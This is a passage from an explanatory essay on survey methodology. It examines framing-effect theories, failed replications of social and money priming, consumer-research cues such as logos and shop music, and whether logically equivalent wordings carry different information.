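None of the established theories predicts the whole pattern. Prospect theory does not specify how people treat a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved". If they treat it as a gain of zero, completing the description should not weaken the effect, but the effect fell by more than half. The theory also has trouble explaining the fourth row of the table, where leaving out the zero outcome removed the usual effect and slightly reversed it.

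Fuzzy-trace theory explains the fourth row better, and it also predicts the very large effect in the third, where "some" is contrasted directly with "none". But when the descriptions are complete, the comparisons favouring the sure option and those favouring the gamble should cancel out, and all three versions of the theory that DeKay tested predicted no effect. The proposal that people read "200" as "at least 200" also fails in this case, because a complete description accounts for everyone.

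The explicated valence account, which Mark Tombu and David Mandel proposed in 2015, comes closer. On this account, people respond to whether a description mentions good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. DeKay and Dou scored these descriptions +1, −1 and 0, and predicted preference for the gamble by subtracting the sure option's score from the gamble's. This gives 0 − 1 = −1 for the standard gain version and 0 − (−1) = +1 for the standard loss version, which matches the usual framing effect. The formula also predicts the very large effect in the third row and the reversal in the fifth. It still predicts no effect for complete descriptions, where every score is 0.

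DeKay fixed this by assuming that negating an outcome is milder than saying it happens to no one. "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". DeKay therefore shrank the range of scores for the sure option, and a factor of 0.61 fitted the choices best. Under gains, "200 people will be saved" still scores +1, but "400 people will not be saved" scores −0.23 instead of −1. The complete sure option scores the average of the two, about +0.39. Under losses the signs reverse, so it scores about −0.39.

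The complete gamble still scores 0, so the sure option has an advantage of 0.39 under gains and a disadvantage of 0.39 under losses. The predicted framing effect is 39% of the standard one, close to the 42% that DeKay observed when effects were measured in percentage points. With this change, the gain or loss wording had no significant effect beyond what the scores explained.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because DeKay added this version after planning the study and estimated the 0.61 from the same choices. But the same factor also accounted for the remaining effect in DeKay and Dou's two earlier samples, which is a fairer test. The revised account is the best available explanation of that effect, though nobody has yet tested it on data collected for the purpose.

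If this explanation is right, a survey writer can reduce the effect further by avoiding negations. Kühberger describes a 2001 experiment by James Druckman in which participants read that, under the sure option, 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. With both outcomes stated, people no longer favoured either the sure option or the gamble.

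## What the replications of priming studies found

Premise 2 is about cues that have nothing to do with the options. Much of the support for it came from priming experiments, in which people see or read something (the prime) and then do a task that seems unrelated.

### From faster recognition to slower walking

People recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse". This type of effect, called semantic priming, is well established. In a typical experiment, people see a string of letters and press a button to indicate whether it is a word. The usual explanation is that memory links related ideas, so reading "nurse" partly activates the idea of a doctor, and the reader then needs less visual information to recognise the word. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance?*, report that hundreds of laboratories have replicated such effects.

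Social priming extends priming from recognition to judgement and behaviour. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes an early experiment by Srull and Wyer in which people unscrambled sentences and then rated Donald, a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. Those given sentences about hostile acts rated him as more hostile than those given neutral sentences did. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, cite a 2004 meta-analysis that estimated the effect of such primes on impressions of other people at d = 0.35 but did not assess publication bias.

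In 1996 the psychologists John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows claimed that primes could also change what people do. They had students unscramble sentences, which for half the students contained words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle", "bingo" and "Florida". A confederate with a stopwatch then timed each student walking down the hallway. Those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly. The experiment and its repetition had 30 participants each, and the effects were very large (d = 1.04 and 0.79).

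Psychologists attribute such results to a "perception-behaviour link", in which words about old age activate the idea of old people, which activates the idea of slowness, which makes the reader walk slowly without noticing. Pashler and colleagues point out that each extra step is open to other influences, such as whether the person is in a hurry, so the effect should weaken with each step. Yet seven well-known social priming effects had an effect size (d) between 0.44 and 1.06, while a large semantic priming experiment had a d of only 0.06. A reliable semantic priming effect can still have a small d because reaction times vary so much between people. Since the comparison uses only one semantic experiment, it gives reason to suspect the social priming results but does not refute them.

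### The walking experiment in Brussels

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment with 120 students in Brussels and replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors. The students who had read old-age words took 6.27 seconds on average to walk the 9.75 metres, and the others took 6.39. This small difference was opposite to the predicted direction and well within what chance would produce.

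They then tested whether the people running an experiment could produce the effect themselves. They recruited ten experimenters, told half of them that primed participants would walk more slowly, and told the other half that they would walk faster. The experimenters knew which participants had read the old-age words. They timed the walks with a stopwatch while the sensors recorded them too. These are the average times in seconds:

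| Experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

The sensors showed that primed participants walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. When the experimenter expected faster walking, the stopwatch showed a speed-up of 0.63 seconds that the sensors did not detect, so the experimenters had mistimed the walks in the direction they expected. This second experiment was small, with only 50 participants and five experimenters per expectation. It shows how expectations could create a priming effect, but it does not establish that they created Bargh's.

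Bargh replied in a blog post that he later took down. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, an August 2026 post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, reviews his objections. Bargh said that neither the person who gave out the task nor the person who timed the students knew which of them were primed. If so, their expectations do not explain the 1996 result, but it remains unclear why the first Brussels experiment found no effect. He also argued that Doyen and colleagues had drawn attention to walking by telling people to go straight down the hall. Their article reports only that they directed participants to the end of the corridor, and the students in Bargh's study had been directed to a lift.

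Two of Bargh's objections were more plausible. All 30 sentences in the Brussels study contained an old-age word, which might have made the theme too obvious. When asked what the sentences were about, participants did pick out a picture of an old person more often than chance, but 96% saw no connection between the sentences and their walking. Bargh also suggested that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen and colleagues had chosen replacement words by surveying 80 people about old age, whereas the 1996 study had not measured its participants' associations. Axel Cleeremans, one of the Brussels researchers, later reported that the team had run another replication to meet Bargh's criticisms and that it had also failed.

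There had been disappointing results before Brussels. In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age and neutral primes twice and found a d of 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. Their paper was about a different effect, and they suggested that an extra task between the prime and the walk had weakened the old-age effect. Schimmack combined 15 tests from the eight articles available by 2012 and, after correcting for publication bias, estimated an average d of 0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.71). The published evidence was therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a large one.

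### Why 15 people per group cannot settle the question

The original experiments had too little statistical power. Power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real and of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

With n people in each of two groups, chance alone makes d vary from study to study with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). For groups of 15, this is √(2/15) ≈ 0.37. To be significant at the usual 5% level, an effect has to be about 2.05 times as large:

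2.05 × 0.37 ≈ 0.75

A study of this size can therefore reach significance only if the observed d is at least 0.75. If the true effect is Schimmack's estimate of 0.42, that will happen about 20% of the time, and two such studies will both reach significance about 4% of the time. At that effect size, 80% power would take about 90 people per group. According to *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming* (Sherman and Rivers, 2021), groups of 15 have 80% power only if the true effect is about 1.06.

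Low power also makes published effect sizes misleading when journals publish mainly significant results. Suppose 1,000 laboratories run the walking experiment with 15 people per group. If the true effect is d = 0.42, about 200 will find significant slowing, with an average d a little under 1. If there is no effect, about 25 will find significant slowing by chance, with an average d of about 0.9. A reader who sees only the significant results will see almost the same effect size in both cases. Bargh's two results average 0.92, so their size is not evidence that the effect is real.

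Small studies that find no effect are also weak evidence. Sherman and Rivers, who defend priming research, showed this with the word-recognition task. Researchers normally give each person many trials with both related and unrelated primes, and then 17 people are enough for 80% power. When Sherman and Rivers kept only each person's first trial, which meant comparing different people, the well-established effect was no longer significant. They calculated that this design would need 602 people. The Brussels study of 120 students made an effect as large as Bargh's very unlikely, but a study of that size would miss an effect of 0.42 more than a third of the time.

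In his 2011 bestseller, Daniel Kahneman wrote of priming results that "disbelief is not an option". In 2012 he asked priming researchers to resolve doubts about the results by jointly running rigorous replications. Schimmack calculates that a study of 400 people would have had 98% power to detect an effect of d = 0.40. The original researchers never ran the joint study, but independent teams ran large tests of other priming claims.

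### Professors, hooligans and family ties

In 1998, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that people who thought about professors did 13% better on a trivia test than people who thought about football hooligans. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 40 laboratories for their *Registered Replication Report*. In the 23 laboratories that met all the inclusion criteria, with 4,493 participants, the difference was 0.14%, much less than one question on a 30-question test.

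The original authors helped to design a fair test. The *Registered Replication Report* describes two unpublished replications they had run to check the procedure, which found an advantage of 9.3% and 7.6% for men but almost none for women. The laboratories used the same procedure, but O'Donnell and colleagues found no difference between the sexes. Dijksterhuis has since acknowledged to the journalist Tom Chivers that the result "did not pass the test of time" (*What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, Scientific American).

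Pashler and colleagues tested a claim about ratings, which are closer to the subject of premise 2 than walking or trivia. The claim was that people feel less close to their families after marking two distant points on graph paper than after marking two close ones. The original study had reported a d of 0.76. In the replication, participants rated their family bonds on a seven-point scale at 5.36 after marking distant points and 5.39 after marking close ones. Marking distant points had also supposedly lowered people's estimates of the calories in unhealthy food. In the replication, it raised them, but not significantly. The family test had only 22 people in each group, but another team tested 124 people and also found no effect.

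### Seventy close replications

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected the close replications they could find. They included a study only if its authors named the experiment they were repeating and the outcome was a thought, attitude or behaviour. They found 70 replications of 49 findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies.

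The replications found a smaller effect than the original in 66 of 70 cases, and only 12 found a significant effect in the same direction. Success depended almost entirely on who ran the study:

| | At least one original author | Independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Replications | 18 | 52 |
| Significant in the original direction | 12 | 0 |
| Average d | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

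Zero successes in 52 replications is unremarkable if none of the effects exist. A test of a nonexistent effect has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the predicted direction, so 52 tests should produce 1.3 such results on average and will produce none about a quarter of the time. If the true effect were 0.37 in every case, a study with 130 people, close to the median of 132 among the unsuccessful replications, would succeed more than half the time.

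The original authors' results could have arisen without dishonesty. Eleven of the 12 successful replications were not preregistered, so flexible analysis may have helped them succeed, and the 12 had a median of only 60 participants. Across all preregistered replications, the average effect size (d) was 0.02.

The independent teams tested only 35 of the 49 findings and did not choose them at random. Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics may have picked the claims they found least believable. Their own search covered only one database and may have missed some replications. They argue that defenders of social priming now bear the burden of proof, which is a weaker claim than that the effect does not exist.

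### Why a larger meta-analysis reached the opposite conclusion

Dai and colleagues covered far more research and concluded that priming is real and robust. They combined 351 studies in which researchers showed people an incidental prime or a neutral one, then measured behaviour such as task performance, donations or product choice. The average effect size (d) was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.40). Even the unpublished studies averaged 0.26, compared with 0.39 for the published ones.

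The two reviews disagree mainly because they averaged different kinds of study. Most of the 351 studies were original experiments, which are more exposed to publication bias. Only three of the 224 reports on these studies mentioned preregistration, and the 13 results from those three had an average d of 0.02.

Dai and colleagues did try to correct for publication bias, but the answer depends heavily on what they assume about the missing studies:

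| Correction | Average d |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| Adjusting for larger effects in small studies | 0.29 |
| Severe bias towards significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Extreme bias towards significant results, by another method | 0.14 |
| Severe bias towards significant results in the predicted direction only | 0.03 |

They prefer the corrections that assume bias in both directions, because their data include negative effects as well as positive ones. But journals can publish some negative results and still favour successful ones. The 0.03 estimate is not decisive either, because a second method that also assumed bias in the predicted direction left the average above zero. The corrections cannot establish how many failed studies are missing, whereas a large preregistered replication does not require guessing that number.

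Dai and colleagues give two reasons for discounting the preregistered results. There are only thirteen of them, and replicators can also make choices that favour the result they expect, including a failure, which journals may now find interesting. The first point is fair, since the confidence interval is wide, running from −0.20 to 0.24. The second applies less well to the test of professor priming, which was based on the original authors' own procedure. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that Dai and colleagues apply a double standard, because they count positive results without preregistration as evidence but treat preregistered failures as inconclusive.

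Schimmack also criticises them for not reporting a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study is likely to fall. Their figures imply that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.40, which gives a 95% range from roughly −0.4 to 1.15. Even if the average of 0.37 were free of bias, about one prime in six would have the opposite of the predicted effect. A market researcher therefore cannot tell from the average whether a particular poster on the wall will raise ratings, lower them or do nothing.

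His complaint that 84% of the results came from primes people could see matters less here. It counts against the claim that primes work outside awareness, but a rating changed by an irrelevant cue is no more reliable if the respondent noticed the cue. A bigger limitation for premise 2 is that Dai and colleagues excluded attitudes, intentions and other self-reports. For example, they left out the Many Labs replications of flag priming because those studies measured political attitudes. Their average therefore covers some choices but no ratings, while Mac Giolla and colleagues included both attitudes and behaviour.

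### The hidden-moderator defence

Defenders of social priming argue that replications fail because they differ from the original study in some unknown moderator, a condition that changes the size of an effect. This is plausible because a prime is supposed to work through the associations it activates, and these vary between places and generations. "Florida" may suggest retirement to a student in New York and beaches to one in Brussels. An exact copy of the original materials could therefore activate different associations in new participants. The argument also explains why original authors succeed more often at replication, since they may know how to adapt the materials to their participants.

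Mac Giolla and colleagues found that chance differences between samples account for virtually all the variation among the 52 independent replications, in which more than 160 researchers took part. If priming worked only under the right conditions, the results should vary by more than chance, because some teams would happen on those conditions and find an effect while others would not. If each replication had even a one-in-ten chance of finding the right conditions and getting a significant result, the probability of all 52 failing would be about 0.4%.

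Explaining a failed replication by a moderator is more convincing when supporters of the effect named the moderator in advance, because others can then test it. The difference between men and women in professor priming was named in advance, and it disappeared in the larger study. Supporters can always propose another moderator after a failure, but survey designers cannot correct for an effect that only its discoverers can produce, under conditions they cannot describe.

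### Which incidental cues remain in question

Some researchers now claim only that primes affect people who already have a relevant goal. The psychologist Esther Papies has found that words such as "diet" and "trim figure" on a menu lead to healthier choices, but only among people who value a healthy diet. Dai and colleagues similarly found that priming a behaviour did not promote it in people who placed a low value on it, though that finding rests on at most eight results. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, defend a related claim about achievement words and pictures at work. Critics again suspect publication bias and low power in that research.

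Even if these effects are real, they only weakly support premise 2. The word "diet" on a menu may remind a dieter of her own goal, and a choice that reflects that goal is not obviously distorted.

The independent replications leave little room for a general effect of subtle primes, since the upper end of their confidence interval is a d of 0.03. This limit applies to the average of the effects those teams tested, not to every cue a respondent might encounter. Semantic priming also still occurs, so an earlier question can make some ideas come to mind more easily. The walking experiment is not evidence that some other cue changes people's choices or ratings, and such a claim needs evidence for that particular cue.

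## Money, logos and other incidental cues in consumer research

Consumer researchers have offered evidence that many incidental cues affect consumers, including banknotes on a poster, a logo on a screen, music in a shop and the position of a product on a page. If these cues change ratings and stated choices, premise 2 could hold for consumers even though the experiments on old-age words and professors failed to replicate.

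### The 2006 money experiments

The most influential claims concern money. Vohs, Mead and Goode (2006), in *The Psychological Consequences of Money*, proposed that reminders of money make people feel self-sufficient, so that they prefer to be alone and neither ask for help nor offer it. They reported nine experiments, all with results in the predicted direction. In four of them, people unscrambled phrases, and for some participants half of the phrases were about money. These are the average results:

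| Outcome | Money phrases | Neutral phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on a puzzle before asking for help | 314 | 186 |
| Data sheets that people offered to code for the experimenter | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Seconds spent helping a confused stranger | 67 | 148 |
| Donation to a student fund, out of $2 | $0.77 | $1.34 |

In the experiment most like a consumer survey, participants sat at a desk facing a poster of banknotes, a seascape or a flower garden. They made nine choices between an activity for one person and an activity for several, such as four personal cooking lessons or a catered dinner for four. Those facing the banknotes chose more of the solitary activities, with an effect size (d) of 0.59 or 1.06 depending on the comparison group. If a poster can change people's choices in this way, a room's decoration could bias any questionnaire they fill in there.

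The experiments were small, with 35 to 61 participants in two or three groups. Four of them compared only two groups, and all four results were barely significant. If money had no effect, differences at least that large would occur by chance about 4% to 5% of the time. It is unusual for four results to fall so close together just under the 5% threshold for significance. Flexible analysis or unreported failures could explain the pattern.

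### Replications of money priming

The best-known failed replications tested a later claim. In 2013, Eugene Caruso, Vohs and two colleagues reported that reminders of money, such as a faint picture of banknotes behind the instructions, increased people's support for free markets and social inequality. In *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?* (2015), Rohrer, Pashler and Harris repeated four of these experiments with larger samples and found an average d of 0.03. They later learned that Caruso's team had also found several null effects in the same line of research. The first Many Labs project tested the claim in 36 samples. Including two further experiments by Rohrer's team, only one of the 42 replication results was significant.

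In *Money Priming Can Change People's Thoughts, Feelings, Motivations, and Behaviors*, Vohs replied that the replications differed from the original studies in important ways. For example, three of the original experiments used students at the University of Chicago, which is famous for economics, and such students may view money unusually favorably. She also listed 63 results that supported money priming and counted 165 experiments in all.

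A long list of successes is weak evidence if it leaves out the failures. Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016), in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, examined 14 results from the 2006 and 2013 papers, of which 12 were significant. Even if the average effect in those papers was accurate, the studies had only about a 55% chance of detecting it, so about eight significant results would be expected, and 12 or more would occur less than 2% of the time. Vadillo and colleagues found similar signs of bias in the results that Vohs listed, many of which were only just significant. One of their tests suggested that some of the effects might be real, but it depended heavily on three results.

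*A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) covers 246 experiments, about 100 of them unpublished. It measures effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.

| Experiments | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 246 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| Published | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Unpublished | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
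| 47 preregistered | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

The last row is less decisive than it looks, because 38 of the 47 preregistered experiments measured support for the existing social system, which is close to what Rohrer's team had already tested. Only one measured behaviour. The preregistered results are therefore weak evidence about helping, which was central to the 2006 paper, or about shopping.

One of Lodder and colleagues' results directly supports premise 2. Reminders of money changed how people evaluated products (g = 0.34 after a correction for publication bias, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.52). No other commonly studied outcome remained significant after that correction. However, the estimate comes from at most seven experiments, too few to measure publication bias well. Lodder and colleagues also counted an effect as positive if it went the way the researchers had predicted. The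 0.34 could therefore combine higher ratings in some experiments with lower ratings in others, so a company could not use it to correct its own survey. A reminder of money may also make a shopper think about the price, so it is not clearly irrelevant to judging a product.

Caruso himself took part in the most thorough test. Caruso, Shapira and Landy (2017), in *Show Me the Money*, ran three preregistered experiments with 4,649 people in total. They compared five reminders of money:

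- a faint image of $100 bills behind the instructions
- choosing new sizes for banknotes
- the scrambled phrases from 2006
- writing about a future life with plenty of money
- writing about what money means to them

In the first experiment, participants completed unfinished words to test whether the reminders had brought money to mind. Four of the five had, but none of the five consistently changed any of the other answers, including choices between solitary and shared activities adapted from the poster experiment. When the researchers averaged all the outcomes, the few significant effects in the first two experiments went against the prediction.

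In the third experiment, 332 people in two Chicago laboratories worked on the unsolvable puzzle from one of the 2006 experiments. With about 55 people per group, the experiment had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect size of d = 0.65, but none of the reminders significantly changed how long people worked before asking for help. University of Chicago students also responded to the reminders no differently from other residents, which counts against Vohs's explanation.

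Caruso and colleagues showed that a reminder can bring money to mind without changing what people then say or do. However, none of their three experiments exactly replicated an earlier study, and many participants dropped out of the two conducted online. Participants also did not rate any products, so the experiments did not test the most relevant result in Lodder and colleagues' review.

### Logos and shop music

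Fitzsimons, Chartrand and Fitzsimons (2008), in *Automatic Effects of Brand Exposure on Motivated Behavior*, claimed that seeing a logo makes people behave in line with the brand's image. In the best-known experiment, 341 students took what they thought was an eyesight test while an Apple or IBM logo flashed on the screen too briefly for them to notice. They then listed uses for a brick, and those shown the Apple logo gave more creative answers than those shown the IBM logo. In another experiment, people who saw the Disney logo behaved more honestly than those who saw the logo of E!, an entertainment channel. Duke Today's *Logo Can Make You 'Think Different'* (2008) presented the Apple effect as applying to both Mac and PC users.

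No independent close replication appears to be on record. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research* page, part of an online atlas of replications, had no entry for the study as of August 2026. The finding also does not directly support premise 2, because it concerns honesty and creativity (such as how many uses students think of for a brick) rather than opinions of products.

A study of music and wine is more relevant because it measured purchases. In 1997, the psychologists Adrian North, David Hargreaves and Jennifer McKendrick set up a display of French and German wines in an English supermarket. Over two weeks they alternated French accordion music with German brass-band music. Shoppers bought the following numbers of bottles:

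| Music | French wine | German wine |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 8 |
| German | 12 | 22 |

French wine made up 83% of sales when French music played and 35% when German music played. Most of the buyers who answered a questionnaire said the music had not influenced their choice.

That difference of 48 percentage points is nearly as large as the one in the original disease problem, which shrank by about half when other researchers repeated the study. The wine study also provides weaker evidence than 82 independent purchases would, because the music varied by day and not by shopper, and customers on the same day share other influences, such as the weather or a coming holiday. The study lasted two weeks, so there were few days to compare. A retailer would need to see the result in other shops before relying on an effect of this size.

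### Ten sensory-marketing findings

Sensory marketing uses sights, sounds and other sensations to influence what shoppers think and buy. Two researchers chose ten findings from this field, each from a paper with more than 100 citations, and repeated them in a preregistered online survey of 823 Japanese adults. Only two of the ten replicated, with effects about half the original size. These are some of the results for cues that failed:

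| Cue | Outcome | With the cue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy dish on the left of an unhealthy one, not the right | Chose the healthy dish | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Product turned towards the person's dominant hand, not the other | Intention to buy | 3.39 | 3.36 |
| Round logo, not an angular one | Comfort of the product | 5.33 | 5.34 |
| Logo that suggests movement, not a static one | Attitude to the brand | 5.64 | 5.59 |

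The survey was large enough to rule out all but small effects of most of these cues. For example, the original study of product orientation implies a d of about 0.87 for intention to buy, whereas the upper end of the replication's confidence interval is about 0.15.

As with the reminders of money, participants noticed some of the cues but did not change their judgement of the product. They saw more movement in the dynamic logo (5.85 against 5.00), but did not like the brand more. They also paid more attention to a product in strong colours (5.30 against 4.75), but did not think it was larger.

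Both successful replications concerned the sound of brand names. People tend to associate vowels made at the front of the mouth, as in "see", with small and fast things, and those made at the back, as in "soon", with large and heavy things. In one result, 72% of participants matched a heavier vacuum cleaner with the invented name that had back vowels. But participants compared two names side by side, and the question was about the names, so this isn't evidence about incidental cues.

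Another of the ten studies is a better test because each participant saw only one name. Participants who saw an ice cream called "Frosh" rated it as richer, smoother and creamier than those who saw "Frish" did, with a d of about 0.19, but they did not rate the brand better overall. The researchers counted this replication as a failure because it did not confirm the original paper's other prediction, about when people would disregard the name. Even so, the result suggests a name can slightly change how people rate a particular quality.

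Most of the original studies had tested Western students in laboratories, while the survey's Japanese participants completed all ten tasks online in about ten minutes. The survey tested only visual cues and the sounds of names, so its results do not show whether a scent in a shop or the feel of a package affects judgement.

### What the wider replication record covers

The psychologists Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested other recent findings for their blog, Data Colada. In *Data Replicada* (2019), they announced a series of close, preregistered replications of studies from the two leading behavioural marketing journals. They chose well-designed ones with surprising results, aimed for samples at least 2.5 times the original size and promised to report every outcome. Data Colada's *Replication* archive lists ten instalments, published between 2019 and 2021.

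Most of the ten findings did not replicate. The FORRT atlas lists six of them, with one success, one mixed result and four failures. The success concerned how people choose wine for a group. One of the failures was closer to premise 2. It claimed that showing several copies of a product together makes the product seem more effective.

As of August 2026, the atlas listed 38 studies from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, with 7 recorded as successful (18%), 7 as mixed and 24 as failed. The 38 studies were not a random sample, so the success rate doesn't estimate how much of the journal's research is sound. Data Replicada or the sensory-marketing project tested 12 of the findings, deliberately choosing surprising or influential results that were easy to test. Of these 12, 9 failed and 1 clearly succeeded. Among the other 26, 6 succeeded, 5 were mixed and 15 failed. Six of those 26 concern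 scarcity or tight budgets, which suggests that replicators concentrate on a few subjects.

Selection can also favour successful replications. By 2015, the replication section of another marketing journal had published 30 replications, 27 of them successful. Simmons and Nelson note that journals are reluctant to publish replications, whether successful or failed, so the published record depends heavily on what editors find interesting.

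The atlas is also limited as a scorecard because some of its studies, such as one on how people's taste in music develops, have nothing to do with incidental cues. It takes some outcomes from a paper's abstract, as FORRT's *Mere exposure to money increases endorsement of free-market systems and social inequality* entry does for the replication by Rohrer's team.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate for business research in general in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April. They started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, completed replications for 164 papers, and found a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3%. The replications were unlikely to fail for lack of participants, since their median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%.

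The success rate for business journals was 47.2%, or 17 of 36 papers. The typical effect fell from a correlation of 0.24 to 0.10, or roughly from a d of 0.49 to 0.20 when comparing two equal groups. With only 36 papers, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 63%. The category also includes management and organisational behaviour, so the figure does not describe consumer research alone.

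The *Nature* sample was not completely random either. Tyner and colleagues drew the eligible papers at random, but then had to match them with teams that had the time, money and expertise to repeat the studies. Teams completed replications for only 36 of 294 eligible business papers. Still, nobody selected the papers in the original pool for being surprising, so 47% is a better starting estimate than 18% for an ordinary business finding. The estimate should be lower for a surprising claim about an incidental cue, because only two of the ten sensory-marketing findings replicated and independent teams could not replicate social priming.

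### How much error unnoticed cues add

A cue can affect individual answers without making a survey misleading. The weather may put one respondent in a good mood and another in a bad one, but over several weeks most of this variation will average out. The effect of a logo at the top of the questionnaire won't average out in the same way, because every respondent sees it, but it won't change the ranking if it raises every product's rating equally.

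The greatest risk comes from a cue that every respondent sees and that favours one option, such as a product's place on the page. A survey writer can remove much of that risk by randomising the order for each respondent. Where such a cue remains, the sensory-marketing results suggest that its effect is usually small. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.15 is a shift of about 0.2 points, which matters only when two options have almost equal scores.

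Unnoticed cues are therefore unlikely to cause serious error in most stated choices. Premise 2 in its general form, that all sorts of irrelevant cues systematically change people's evaluations, lacks good support. There is much better evidence that changes in wording affect evaluations. The Many Labs project confirmed the effect of gain and loss wording but found almost no effect from the picture of banknotes. The case against using answers as ground truth must rest mainly on premise 1.

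Some cues may still matter. The effects of money reminders on product evaluations and of music on purchases each need a large preregistered test. Anchors, the numbers people see before giving an estimate or a price, need separate evidence because they can enter directly into the answer. A company worried about a cue in its own survey can show it to a random half of the respondents. With about 400 people in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2.

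## Whether equivalent wordings carry different information

Wording effects count against using answers as ground truth only if premise 3 also holds, meaning that the two wordings don't differ in any way that ought to matter to the people answering. That premise may fail even for "75% lean" and "25% fat", which describe the same beef. A shopper who reads "25% fat" also learns that somebody chose to mention the fat, and she may learn something about the beef from that choice.

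### Two meanings of "equivalent"

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other, as the two beef labels do. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that this is the wrong standard and propose information equivalence instead. Two frames are information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker uses. If she can infer something relevant, the frames "leak" information, and she has a reason to respond to them differently.

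In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that two statements, A and B, can support different inferences even if each implies the other. A participant knows that a speaker said "A", which is not equivalent to the speaker having said "B". This is their reply to the objection that anything that follows from A also follows from B. The objection would hold if experimenters could give participants the bare fact A, but they argue that this is impossible.

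The rest of the argument is elementary probability. Let C be some background condition, such as the beef being fattier than most. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

C is more probable after the listener hears "A" than after she hears "B". If C matters to her choice, she would lose evidence by ignoring the wording.

The argument shows only that leakage is possible. Anyone can check whether two sentences are logically equivalent by reading them, but Sher and McKenzie point out in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that checking whether they carry the same information requires research into how speakers choose their words.

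### How speakers choose a label

Sher and McKenzie's main hypothesis is that speakers tend to mention whichever attribute is more abundant than expected. To test it, they had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the outcome. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and the others had the reverse. The researchers secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour could come up often. When a die landed on black three times and white three times, 83% of people described the result by the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour on the die, compared with 36% if black was the common colour.

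These percentages show how much a listener could learn. Suppose she has not seen the die and thinks the two kinds equally likely. If she hears "black three times out of six", the probability that black was the rare colour is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70%

If she hears "white three times out of six", it is

0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 21%

The two reports are logically equivalent, yet they should leave her with very different beliefs about the die.

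Listeners pick up such information. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the glass that had started out full. Follow-up questions showed that participants had not guessed the experiment's purpose, so they probably had not made the inference deliberately.

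A label can also hint at the speaker's opinion. A 1989 study found that people playing a supervisor gave a research team a larger budget if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead asked people to describe a team to a supervisor, after reading about either a brilliant team or an incompetent one with the same success rate. People who had read about the brilliant team were more likely to report its record as successes. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

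### Whether the inference changes the rating

Even if a label contains information, listeners' ratings may not depend on it. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do, using 414 students and an imaginary basketball player. One group read either that the player made 40% of his shots or that he missed 60%, then rated his value to a team. A second group read one of the same two descriptions but estimated how many shots a typical player makes. Each estimate then went to someone in a third group, who read both labels ("made 40% of his shots and missed 60%") and rated the player.

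| | Label "made 40%" | Label "missed 60%" | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: rating out of 10 | 4.93 | 3.42 | 0.81 |
| Group 2: estimate of shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% | 0.36 |
| Group 3: rating, by the label their estimator had seen | 5.50 | 4.46 | 0.40 |

People who read "missed" assumed that typical players were better, which made this player look worse. Everyone in the third group read the same description of him, so the gap between their ratings came from the estimates alone. Inference is therefore enough to produce a framing effect, but it is less clear whether it accounts for all of the usual effect. The effect size in the third group was about half that in the first, though this difference was not statistically significant. The text also called the player's record "quite unusual", which may have enlarged both gaps.

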